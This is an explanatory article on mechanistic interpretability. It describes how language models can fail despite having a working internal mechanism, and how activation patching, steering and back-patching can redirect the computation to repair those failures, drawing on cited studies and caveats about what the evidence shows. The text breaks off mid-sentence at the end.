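# Repairing AI model failures by redirecting computation to a mechanism that already works

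## How a model can have a working mechanism and still fail

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Such a model can contain every part it needs to produce the right answer and still give a wrong one, because its computation took a different path. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model never learned the right one and needs more training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, have started to repair such failures by redirecting the computation to the parts that work.

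A model may correctly complete "The main religion in Thailand is" with "Buddhism" in English but get the Japanese version wrong, even though it already has the fact. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced many errors of this kind in one small model to an English-centred recall process. Either non-English prompts engage this process too weakly, or the model fails to convert its English result into the right word in the other language.

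### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in a typical model with seven billion parameters). Every layer holds two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

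$$\tilde r^{\,\ell} = r^{\,\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(r^{\,\ell}), \qquad r^{\,\ell+1} = \tilde r^{\,\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\,\ell}).$$

The attention block consists of attention heads that run in parallel. A head at the current position assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, reads information there and copies the weighted mix to the current position. In the Thailand sentence, heads can bring information about "religion" and "Thailand" to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Textbook formulas join the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix, which hides how separate the heads are. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this calculation is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream.

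An MLP neuron also adds a vector, but always the same one. Only the amount varies with the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde r) = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed vector of neuron $i$ and $m_i$ its strength on this input. The strength can be negative. Rai and colleagues describe a neuron in CodeLlama-7b, a programming model from Meta, whose vector favours the tokens for three and four closing brackets and disfavours the token for one. On prompts that need four brackets its average strength was 1.29. On prompts that need only one it was −1.04, so the same vector now pushed towards the single bracket.

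After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an output matrix, $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. Since the final stream is a sum, its logits are (again leaving out the rescaling) a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\,W_U.$$

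Each head and neuron adds directly to the scores of possible next words, so we can measure how much a single one adds to the score of a single word. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this technique, called direct logit attribution, to study how models recall facts. Because the contributions are summed, a head or neuron can strongly raise the right word's score and the model can still choose a wrong word, if enough of the other parts favor it. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 heads and 131,072 neurons that contribute in this way.

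An activation is the value that a part of the model takes on a particular input, such as the output of a head or neuron, or the residual stream at one layer and position. A mechanism is a set of parts that carry out an identifiable step, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request. Its pathway is the route through layers and token positions by which its result reaches the output. A circuit is the smallest set of connected heads and neurons that researchers have found to account for the model's performance on a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient for the task and don't claim that no smaller one exists.

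### Reading and replacing activations

The simplest way to look inside a model is the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the output matrix, as if the model had ended there. When Lu and colleagues did this to Japanese prompts that their model answered correctly, the English answer on average ranked first by layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used a more sensitive method, which inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it. This method recovered names from early layers where the lens did not rank them among its top tokens, so failing to find an answer with the lens is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

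Reading an activation does not show that the model uses it. Activation patching tests that, by replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation recorded in another. The run that supplies the activation is the donor and the run that receives it is the recipient. In the notation of Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the result of a patch is

$$m = P\big(M_A(R;\,A(C))\big).$$

Here $C$ is the donor prompt, $A(C)$ is the value that activation $A$ takes on it, and $M_A(R;\,\cdot)$ is the model running on the recipient prompt $R$ with $A$ set to that value. $P$ is whatever the experimenter measures at the output. Suppose the donor prompt is "The Louvre is in", the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and $P$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If copying the output of one MLP block from the donor run to the recipient run raises $P$ sharply, that output carried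 information about which landmark the sentence names. The two prompts have the same language, grammar and kind of question, so the patch doesn't change these.

Copying an activation from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from a bad run into a good one tests whether it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word removes "Prize". But if the experimenter starts from a prompt of random words and restores one part at a time, only the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, because the head can supply "Nobel" but not "Peace". The pattern reverses when either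 of two heads can do a job alone, since restoring either one is enough but damaging only one changes nothing.

Repair by patching is a restoration experiment in which activations from a case that works (the donor) are copied into the failing case (the recipient). The repair needs activations that are sufficient to correct the answer, but sufficiency is easy to show late in the network. The neuron's output in the Nobel example already includes the effects of everything before it, so restoring it would correct the answer wherever the original fault was.

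A gentler intervention adds something to the residual stream and overwrites nothing. If $h$ is the stream at some layer and position, a steering vector $v$ changes it to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers usually obtain $v$ by averaging the activations over a set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over a set that does not. The particulars of each prompt largely cancel out, and what remains is the difference between the two sets. A patch carries the donor's particulars along with it.

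A steering vector $v$ does not necessarily have a predictable effect, even though the formulas for adding it to the residual stream are additive. John Hewitt notes in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that every later layer computes its own contribution non-linearly from the altered stream, so the change at the output is neither $v$ nor any simple function of $v$. Experiments have shown that steering often works, but each new vector must also be tested.

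### Four ways to fail

From outside, a failure is just a wrong word. Inside, at least four different things may have happened.

A model may fail because the prompt activates a working mechanism only weakly or not at all. Lu and colleagues' model got 56.1% right when asked simply to translate the expected answers out of English. When it had reached the correct English answer by itself during a recall prompt, it translated that answer correctly only about 40% of the time. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of words, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the recall prompts left some of the model's translating ability unused.

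The mechanism may also deliver its result too late. A transformer runs its layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in layer 8 can't help answer a question that the model first forms in layer 12. Biran and colleagues studied this with queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They collected queries that a model failed even though it answered both halves correctly when asked separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate name (here, John Lennon) first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. That fits the explanation, but only four of the six models they tested showed a delay in the failed cases, and one of those delays was tiny. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B,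 the name appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases. Back-patching provides better evidence. It copies the activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and runs the model on from there, so that the layers holding the second fact can use the intermediate name. For many failed queries, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

A mechanism can also run on time but be outweighed by other components. Rai and colleagues asked seven models to close the brackets in short lines of code. All seven closed one or two brackets without error, but most did badly on three and four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four. The researchers then scored each head and neuron separately by applying the logit lens to its output. Most of the components that did well did so for only one number of brackets and added noise for the others. One head near the top of CodeLlama-7b was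 right almost 100% of the time for every number of brackets, while the full model averaged 96%.

That comparison makes the head look slightly better than it is, because its score reflects a choice among the four possible bracket tokens, not the whole vocabulary. CodeLlama also already did well on the task. The GPT-2 models did fail, but none of their components did well on all four versions of the task. For those models, the evidence that better components are being outvoted has to come mainly from whether strengthening them repairs the output.

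Finally, the mechanism may be absent. *What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates two forms of absence. A model may never have formed a computation, such as looking back to an earlier mention of a word and retrieving what followed it. Or it may have the computation but never have learned a fact it needs. One can tell these apart by putting the missing fact into the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it was able to use the fact but had not learned it.

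Redirection can help when a mechanism is unused, produces its result too late or is outweighed by others. It can't help when the mechanism is absent. The remedy then is training or, for a missing fact, supplying it in the prompt. An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this distinction also matters when training is the only repair used. They took 512 facts that a model could supply when asked in isolation but replaced with a competing answer in more natural text. Further training that simply restated the facts left accuracy on an unseen phrasing at 84.0%, barely above the control group's 82.0%. Training the model to produce the same facts in natural text raised it to 93.4%.

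These categories overlap. A mechanism that a prompt engages weakly adds little to the logits, so other components also outweigh it. One task can involve several failures, and a model that misses facts in Japanese may be unable to recall some of them in English either. The categories are still useful because they suggest different repairs: adding a signal that engages the idle mechanism, supplying the late result earlier in the computation, or giving more weight to the component that is outweighed.

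### From analysis to repair

Patching began as a way to explain a model's behaviour. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find which parts of GPT-2 carried gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13. To find the neurons behind the shift, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set a chosen neuron to the value it would have had with "man", and measured the ratio again. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

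Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching as a method of analysis and remarked that it could also improve performance. A year later, Lu and colleagues and Rai and colleagues built interventions specifically to raise accuracy. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 papers under the heading of practical use and observed that patching for diagnosis and patching for control are the same operation with different objectives. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) responded to a growing worry that much of the work had changed nothing in practice. They proposed that the field judge its findings by whether they enable decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

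Repairing a deployed model may involve the same operation as a diagnostic experiment, but with less information. In the experiment, the researcher knows the right answer, can copy activations from a run that contains it, and can try every layer until something works. In deployment, nobody has supplied the answer. A back-patch selected because it produced the correct name therefore shows that a repair exists, but not how to choose it in advance.

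Most of the repairs that researchers have proposed follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Find a case that works. It should resemble the failure as closely as possible: the same question in English, or each half of a two-part question alone. It should also work for the right reason. Biran and colleagues threw out queries that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where it already gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is".
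2. Locate the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and only then moving to single heads and neurons. Fine-grained patching is slow because each patch needs its own run of the model. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the patches at once from two forward runs and one backward run, about 30,000 times faster by his estimate for one version of GPT-2. The estimates are decent for small activations such as the output of a head and poor for the whole residual stream.
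3. Intervene. One can copy an activation, add a vector, rescale a head or a neuron, or edit the weights. Only a weight edit persists when the model runs normally afterwards. The layer and the strength are usually matters of trial, which calls for a set of examples reserved for choosing them.
4. Test on new cases, and on unrelated tasks that the repair ought to leave alone. How new the cases are deserves a look. Rai and colleagues kept separate training, development and test sets for each number of brackets, and they also ran a general coding benchmark to check for damage. But they built all the bracket prompts for a given number from one template, so a test prompt differed from a training prompt only in a three-digit number.

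## Testing whether a working mechanism exists and where a failure departs from it

Diagnosis can start with the model's answers alone. If two prompts need the same step and the model succeeds on one of them, it can perform that step at least sometimes. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, built five pairs of tasks on this principle for models that accept both images and text. In one pair, the model counts the bananas in a picture and in a written list of the same objects. The models usually did better with text. Success on the list shows that a model can count, so its errors on the picture probably come from how it handles the picture.

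Closely matched prompts leave fewer possible explanations for a difference in the model's behavior. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts with one-word answers and gave all the prompts in a task the same layout, so that a given position always held the same kind of token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) states that, in general, the two prompts used for patching should differ only in the feature under study and agree in form, length and division into tokens. Templates make this possible for simple tasks, but it is much harder with natural text. A question in English and its Japanese translation will rarely meet the requirement.

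### Circuit, store and use

A wrong answer to a factual question doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or fails to use it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In a circuit failure, the computation is missing. In a store failure, the fact is missing. In a use failure, the answer is available but something else controls the output. These names describe behaviour, not physical modules.

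To tell store failures from use failures, they asked each question in three ways: alone, after a passage containing the answer, and after background text from which they had removed every sentence containing it. They measured $m$, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, and computed

$$\Delta_E = m_{\text{passage}} - m_{\text{alone}}, \qquad D = m_{\text{alone}} - m_{\text{background}}.$$

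A question counts as a store failure if the model prefers the wrong answer without the passage, prefers the right one with it, and $\Delta_E$ is at least 1. It counts as a use failure if the model answers correctly given the question alone, but two different background texts both weaken that answer, even without flipping it, and $D$ averages at least 0.5.

Of 11,997 questions, 2,220 met the rule for store failures. When the researchers instead took 2,048 of the questions that the model failed worst and added the passage, the model chose the right answer for only 31.8%. Most of those failures therefore involved more than a missing fact, so selecting the worst failures can't replace the rule.

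The distinction also helps to predict which remedy works. In the experiment with 512 available facts, adding restatement to practice in natural text raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 95.3%. Chen and colleagues also trained a 350-million-parameter model to address all three kinds of failure in turn and tested it on 640 facts. Each test paired two instructions about the same passage, one requiring the remembered answer and the other requiring the passage's conflicting answer. The model got both right in 5.3% of pairs. Replacing any one stage of the training lowered this to between 1.4% and 3.4%. Every stage helped, but the model had not learned to choose between its sources.

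### Finding where the two runs part

For a use failure, the next step is to find the layer and position where the failing run departs from the working one. The logit lens takes little compute and can narrow the search before patching.

*Attribution Patching* gives an example with GPT-2 Small. The donor prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The recipient prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so the correct next word is "John". In early layers, copying the residual stream from the donor to the recipient changes the answer only if it is done at the second mention of the giver's name. In later layers, it changes the answer only if it is done at the last word. The shift happens around layers 7 and 8, so something in those layers must move the information from the name to the last word. The experiment can't show how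 the model knows that a name should come next, because a name is correct in both prompts.

Attribution patching, the fast substitute for testing every head and neuron in this way, estimates the results from the gradient. With donor prompt $C$, recipient prompt $R$, activation $A$ and output measure $P$ as before,

$$P\big(M_A(R;A(C))\big) - P\big(M(R)\big) \;\approx\; \big(A(C)-A(R)\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial A}\right|_{R}.$$

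The gradient is the rate at which $P$ changes as each number in $A$ changes, measured on the recipient run. Given the gradient, each estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum.

The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) derives the resulting error. It is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ plus a remainder that is usually smaller, where $\delta = A(C)-A(R)$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $P$ with respect to $A$. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched part. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the part itself and almost uncorrelated with it, so earlier corrections that looked only at the part missed most of the curvature. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the error term by the size of the estimate. A result near 0 means the estimate is sound, and a result near 1 means even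 its sign may be wrong. Researchers can screen every part with little compute and correct only the doubtful estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that takes several small steps cut the error by up to 82%.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the estimate also fails where the gradient happens to be near zero, because a part then gets a low score however much it matters. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs reduces this problem. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimates and the effects of real patches ($r = 0.089$). For one type of change to the instructions, the estimates predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative. Attribution patching is good for listing candidates, which then need to be tested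 with real patches.

### Exchanging parts of two circuits

Researchers can use these scores to identify one circuit for the task that works and another for the task that fails. The number of parts the circuits share is weak evidence of whether they do the same job, since different heads and neurons can do the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues found that their text and image circuits shared only 18% of their parts on average, so they tested the effect of swapping parts between the circuits.

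The exchange relies on a score called faithfulness, $F(c,T)$. One runs the model on task $T$, leaves circuit $c$ intact, and replaces every other activation with its value on a prompt that has a different answer. The score is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives: 1 for the full model and 0 when every part has been replaced. Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit by position into a data part $D$ (the list or picture), a query part $Q$ (the question) and a generation part $G$ (the last position). To test the query part, they computed

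$$F\big(c^{D}_{\text{text}} \cup c^{Q}_{\text{image}} \cup c^{G}_{\text{text}},\; T_{\text{text}}\big),$$

did the same in the other direction and averaged. The exchange changes only which parts stay intact. No activation from the picture enters the text run. They then rescaled the result so that 0 was the score with equally many random parts in place of $Q$, and 1 was the original circuit's score.

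The query and generation parts were interchangeable, even though the query parts overlapped by only 12%, but the data parts were not. The failure therefore departs from the working mechanism when the model processes the picture.

A high score after exchanging circuits between tasks can still mislead. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a large circuit for naming a thing's category was also moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and gender bias, probably because of its size. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) ran a circuit for copying a sequence on a task that swaps some of the sequence's items. The circuit scored 0.64 over all tokens but 0.01 on the tokens where the two tasks have different answers. A circuit may also score well because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025)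 points out. Two tasks can also use the same parts connected differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much more overlap in parts than in connections for every pair of tasks it compared.

### Does a successful patch identify the mechanism?

When a patch restores the right answer, it is tempting to conclude that the patched part carries the mechanism. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put this inference through a stress test that separates four kinds of evidence about attention heads:

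- Necessity: removing the head damages the task.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation.
- Repair on the same prompt: after removal, restoring the head's original activation undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the donor's computation.

Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five task families of 25 prompts each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Factual recall was a control family. Quirke set each head's output to zero and looked for sets of up to five heads that damaged one family much more than the others. This gave a clean result in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. A classifier using the activations of these sets could tell the task families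 apart with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy.

For the transfer test, Quirke paired prompts such as "what time is it 3 hours after" and "3 hours before". The patch had to change which answer the model ranked first, not just raise the probability of the donor's answer, and it had to do so more than several control patches. One control used a donor that asked for the same computation as the recipient in other words, and another used a donor with the same answer but a different computation. Quirke also patched prompts with their own activations, to check that patching itself did no harm, and made random changes of the same size.

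For clock times in Qwen, removing the selected heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5 on average, against at most 1.6 in any other family. Restoring the leading head over the prompt alone repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Quirke then moved that head's activation from prompts that add time into prompts that subtract it. The donor's answer became about 3.4 times as probable, but with a control donor that also asked for subtraction, it became about 3.8 times as probable. Unrelated and badly formatted answers also became more probable. The head had carried over something general about the donor prompt, not the operation of adding.

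Eight heads or sets of heads could repair most of their own removal from the prompt side, and none passed the transfer test:

| Model and task | Heads patched | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the donor's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
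| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | no more than controls |
| Mistral, comparison | top five | 0.83 | no more than controls |

A negative result means little if the method could never have produced a positive one, so Quirke tested the method on states known to be reusable. Adding a vector averaged from worked examples to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised success from 27% to 80%. The same vector did not work when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. In one that formed a compact internal state for the operation, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%,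 compared with 33% for the best random direction. Both positive results concern the residual stream, so they don't show that the method would detect a reusable operation in an attention head.

Quirke lists further limits. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and its results for heads lack complete confidence intervals. The prompts followed fixed templates. MLPs and larger groups of heads might carry what the selected heads don't.

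Most repairs also require less than this test does, because a failing prompt usually specifies the right computation already and the donor doesn't have to override a contrary instruction. Quirke's results show that a head can be necessary, readable and able to reverse the effect of its own removal without holding a state that works in other prompts, but they don't show that repairs of this kind will fail.

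### Patches that activate a dormant route

The inference can go wrong in another way when the patch replaces only part of an activation. Researchers often look for a single direction $v$ of length 1 that carries a feature, and patch only the component along it:

$$a_R' = a_R + \big(v\cdot a_C - v\cdot a_R\big)\,v,$$

where $a_C$ and $a_R$ are the donor's and recipient's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

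Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching from a donor with $x=5$ into a recipient with $x=1$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the recipient's hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2+1=5$, the same as the donor's, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The patch used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

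In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block's 3,072 internal values pass through a matrix that produces only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such block to carry the order of the two names in the task with John and Mary. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but the direction failed two checks. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference, by 8%, and removing the disconnected part of the direction cut the effect to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%, and patching the direction without the part that the relevant later heads can't read reduced it by 127.5%. (A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.) Makelov and colleagues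 recommend searching in the residual stream, because nothing at that position can bypass it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the method for training such directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these routes as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the check for a disconnected part rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit itself fails the check, because the patch yields 1.8 instead of 5 when the disconnected part is removed. But that figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch yields 5 again. The misleading direction also yields 5 after rescaling, so this network is too small to show whether the check works.

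Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch that shifted the preference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and that three parts with that much influence would together change it. Both groups found the same strong direction in the residual stream. They disagree about what to call the weak direction in the MLP, but neither recommends treating it as the model's normal mechanism.

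A repair that uses a dormant route isn't necessarily defective. Makelov and colleagues accept that someone who edits a fact intends to change the model. But an edit that works at one location doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler check. They compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the answer the opposite way. Just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained in the usual way moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's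 effect instead of rewarding larger effects. By this standard, even the effect of Makelov and colleagues' good direction was somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

### Controls for a convincing diagnosis

Patching random parts, equal in number and size to the chosen ones, shows how much effect any disturbance would have. A learned direction needs a stricter control, because training can find an effective direction almost anywhere. Makelov and colleagues repeated their search after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The success of the original search was therefore weak evidence of what the MLP had learned.

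Patching from a donor prompt that has the same answer but uses a different computation can test whether a patch transfers the computation or only the answer. Quirke found a set of directions in one Qwen head that seemed to represent choosing from an ordered list, such as picking the largest or the latest item. Adding these directions raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, and adding them more strongly had a larger effect. However, patches from same-answer donors could raise it by about as much, and the intervention changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

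The test prompts should differ from those used to find the part in more than a name or a number. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects, places and sentence templates, and they found overfitting when the training prompts contained few names. Their factual recall experiment was a weaker test because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Training could therefore have produced a direction that simply returns the donor's answer. New wording also matters. When Chen and colleagues trained for choosing between memory and a passage, results improved on familiar instructions, but the improvement didn't transfer reliably to independently phrased ones.

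Finally, the model should write out its answer. Quirke had Qwen solve problems of the form $(a \pm b)\times c$ and found a direction that clearly distinguished plus from minus. Adding it while the model wrote produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials for plus to minus and 0 of 32 for minus to plus, which puts the true rate for each below about 11% with 95% confidence. Problems of the form $(a \pm b)+c$ gave the same result. The evidence is weaker for one of the two switches on $(a \pm b)\times c$, where adding the direction barely affected the output.

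## Copying an internal state to where it is needed

If a model computes a useful result in the wrong place, the most direct repair is to copy it to a place where the model can use it. This takes no training, but it requires knowing which activation to copy and where to put it. Researchers have mostly found that out by trying many choices and checking the model's answers.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues found that when a model correctly completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", early layers identify John Lennon at the word "Imagine". Middle layers carry this information to the last word, where later layers produce "Yoko Ono". If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could link him to Ono have already run.

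Back-patching gives those layers a second chance:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the residual stream at one position in a late layer $s$.
2. Run the model on the same prompt again. At an earlier layer $t$, replace the stream at the same position with the recorded one: $h^{t} \leftarrow h^{s}$, where $t<s$.
3. Continue the run from layer $t$ and let the model write its answer.

The layers between $t$ and $s$ therefore process that position twice, the second time starting from their own earlier output. The method adds no weights and, unlike some earlier repairs for such queries, doesn't require knowing that the missing link is John Lennon.

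Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-step queries from the database Wikidata. For each of six models, they removed shortcut queries, which left about 70,000 to 74,000. From these they sampled a few hundred that the model got wrong even though it answered each half correctly. They tried back-patching at the last word of the first half (here, "Imagine") and at the last word of the whole query.

| Model | Failed queries tested | Layer where the intermediate name first became readable (correct / failed queries) | Repaired by copying at "Imagine" | Repaired by copying at the last word |
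|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

The repair rates of 32% to 66% are easy to misread. Let $c_n(s,t)$ be 1 if the model answers query $n$ correctly after a copy from layer $s$ to layer $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. The table reports

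$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\max_{t<s}\,c_n(s,t).$$

The maximum is inside the sum, so each query gets its own best pair of layers, and nobody can pick that pair without knowing the answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck, especially if the answer is a common one such as a large country. The extra attempts may also explain part of LLaMA 3 70B's higher rate.

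For queries that the models already answered correctly, the score was 100% in every model and at both positions. Biran and colleagues describe this as keeping the correct cases correct, but here too a query counted if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Copying between two neighbouring layers near the top often changes very little, and one such pair is enough for a query to count. The 100% therefore doesn't show how many right answers a particular pair would break.

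The successful layer pairs followed a pattern. In LLaMA 2 13B, copies at "Imagine" worked best when they came from fairly low layers, where the model identifies the performer, and never worked when they went into high layers. Copies at the last word worked best from upper layers into lower ones. This pattern suggests where to start looking for one pair to use on all queries.

These results do not clearly support the explanation that the name arrives too late. If lateness were the main cause, the models with the longest delays should be the easiest to repair. But in Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 2 13B, which have the highest and lowest repair rates in the table, the name appeared slightly earlier on failed queries.

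The timing of the next step offers some support. In five of the six models, Biran and colleagues detected information moving from "Imagine" to the last word earlier on failed queries than on correct ones. In LLaMA 3 8B, this happened at layer 7.5 on average instead of 10.2, well before the name became readable at layer 11.9. Information may therefore have reached the last word before the model had finished identifying Lennon. However, one of their detection methods counted any change in the output on failed queries, but only the loss of the right answer on correct ones. This more lenient test for failed queries could make the movement look earlier than it was.

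Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical method, and they expect visible step-by-step reasoning to work far better if accuracy is the only goal.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) had already described a related repair, and it introduced the method that Biran and colleagues used to read names from activations. One query was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers took the activation at the end of the query, where the model should have worked out "Microsoft", and inserted it at the word "of" just before "the company". They also blocked attention between the two halves of the query, so that the model in effect completed "The current CEO of Microsoft".

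The repair raised Vicuna 13B's accuracy from 19.6% to 50%. But this covers only the 46 of 1,104 queries for which the model could answer both halves, so the gain amounts to 14 queries. A query again counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves and knew where each half ended. A repair for ordinary text would have to work that out.

### Learning which state to send back

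One can train a model to select what to send back instead of searching for the right pair of layers. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) did this in *Back Attention* after studying a harder word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the intermediate name is Maria and the answer is Leopold.

A transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so its activations at "mother" in "Mozart's mother" are the same whether "spouse" or "is" comes next. In both cases, the upper layers at that position prepare to output "Maria". On failed queries, the last position picks up this information at around layer 28 of 32. This leaves few layers to get from Maria to Leopold, and it directly boosts "Maria" as the output.

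Yu and colleagues compared the scores Llama 2 7B gave to three names on each of 568 queries about people. The right name scored highest in 52.3% of cases and the name from the intermediate step in 42.4%. In the other 5.3%, the highest-scoring name answered a question that skipped the first relation, such as who Mozart's own spouse was. These results suggest that the right answer emerges late and that the intermediate name often outscores it.

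Back attention adds one small attention block that lets a low layer read from higher ones. The model first runs normally and stores its activations. The new block then computes

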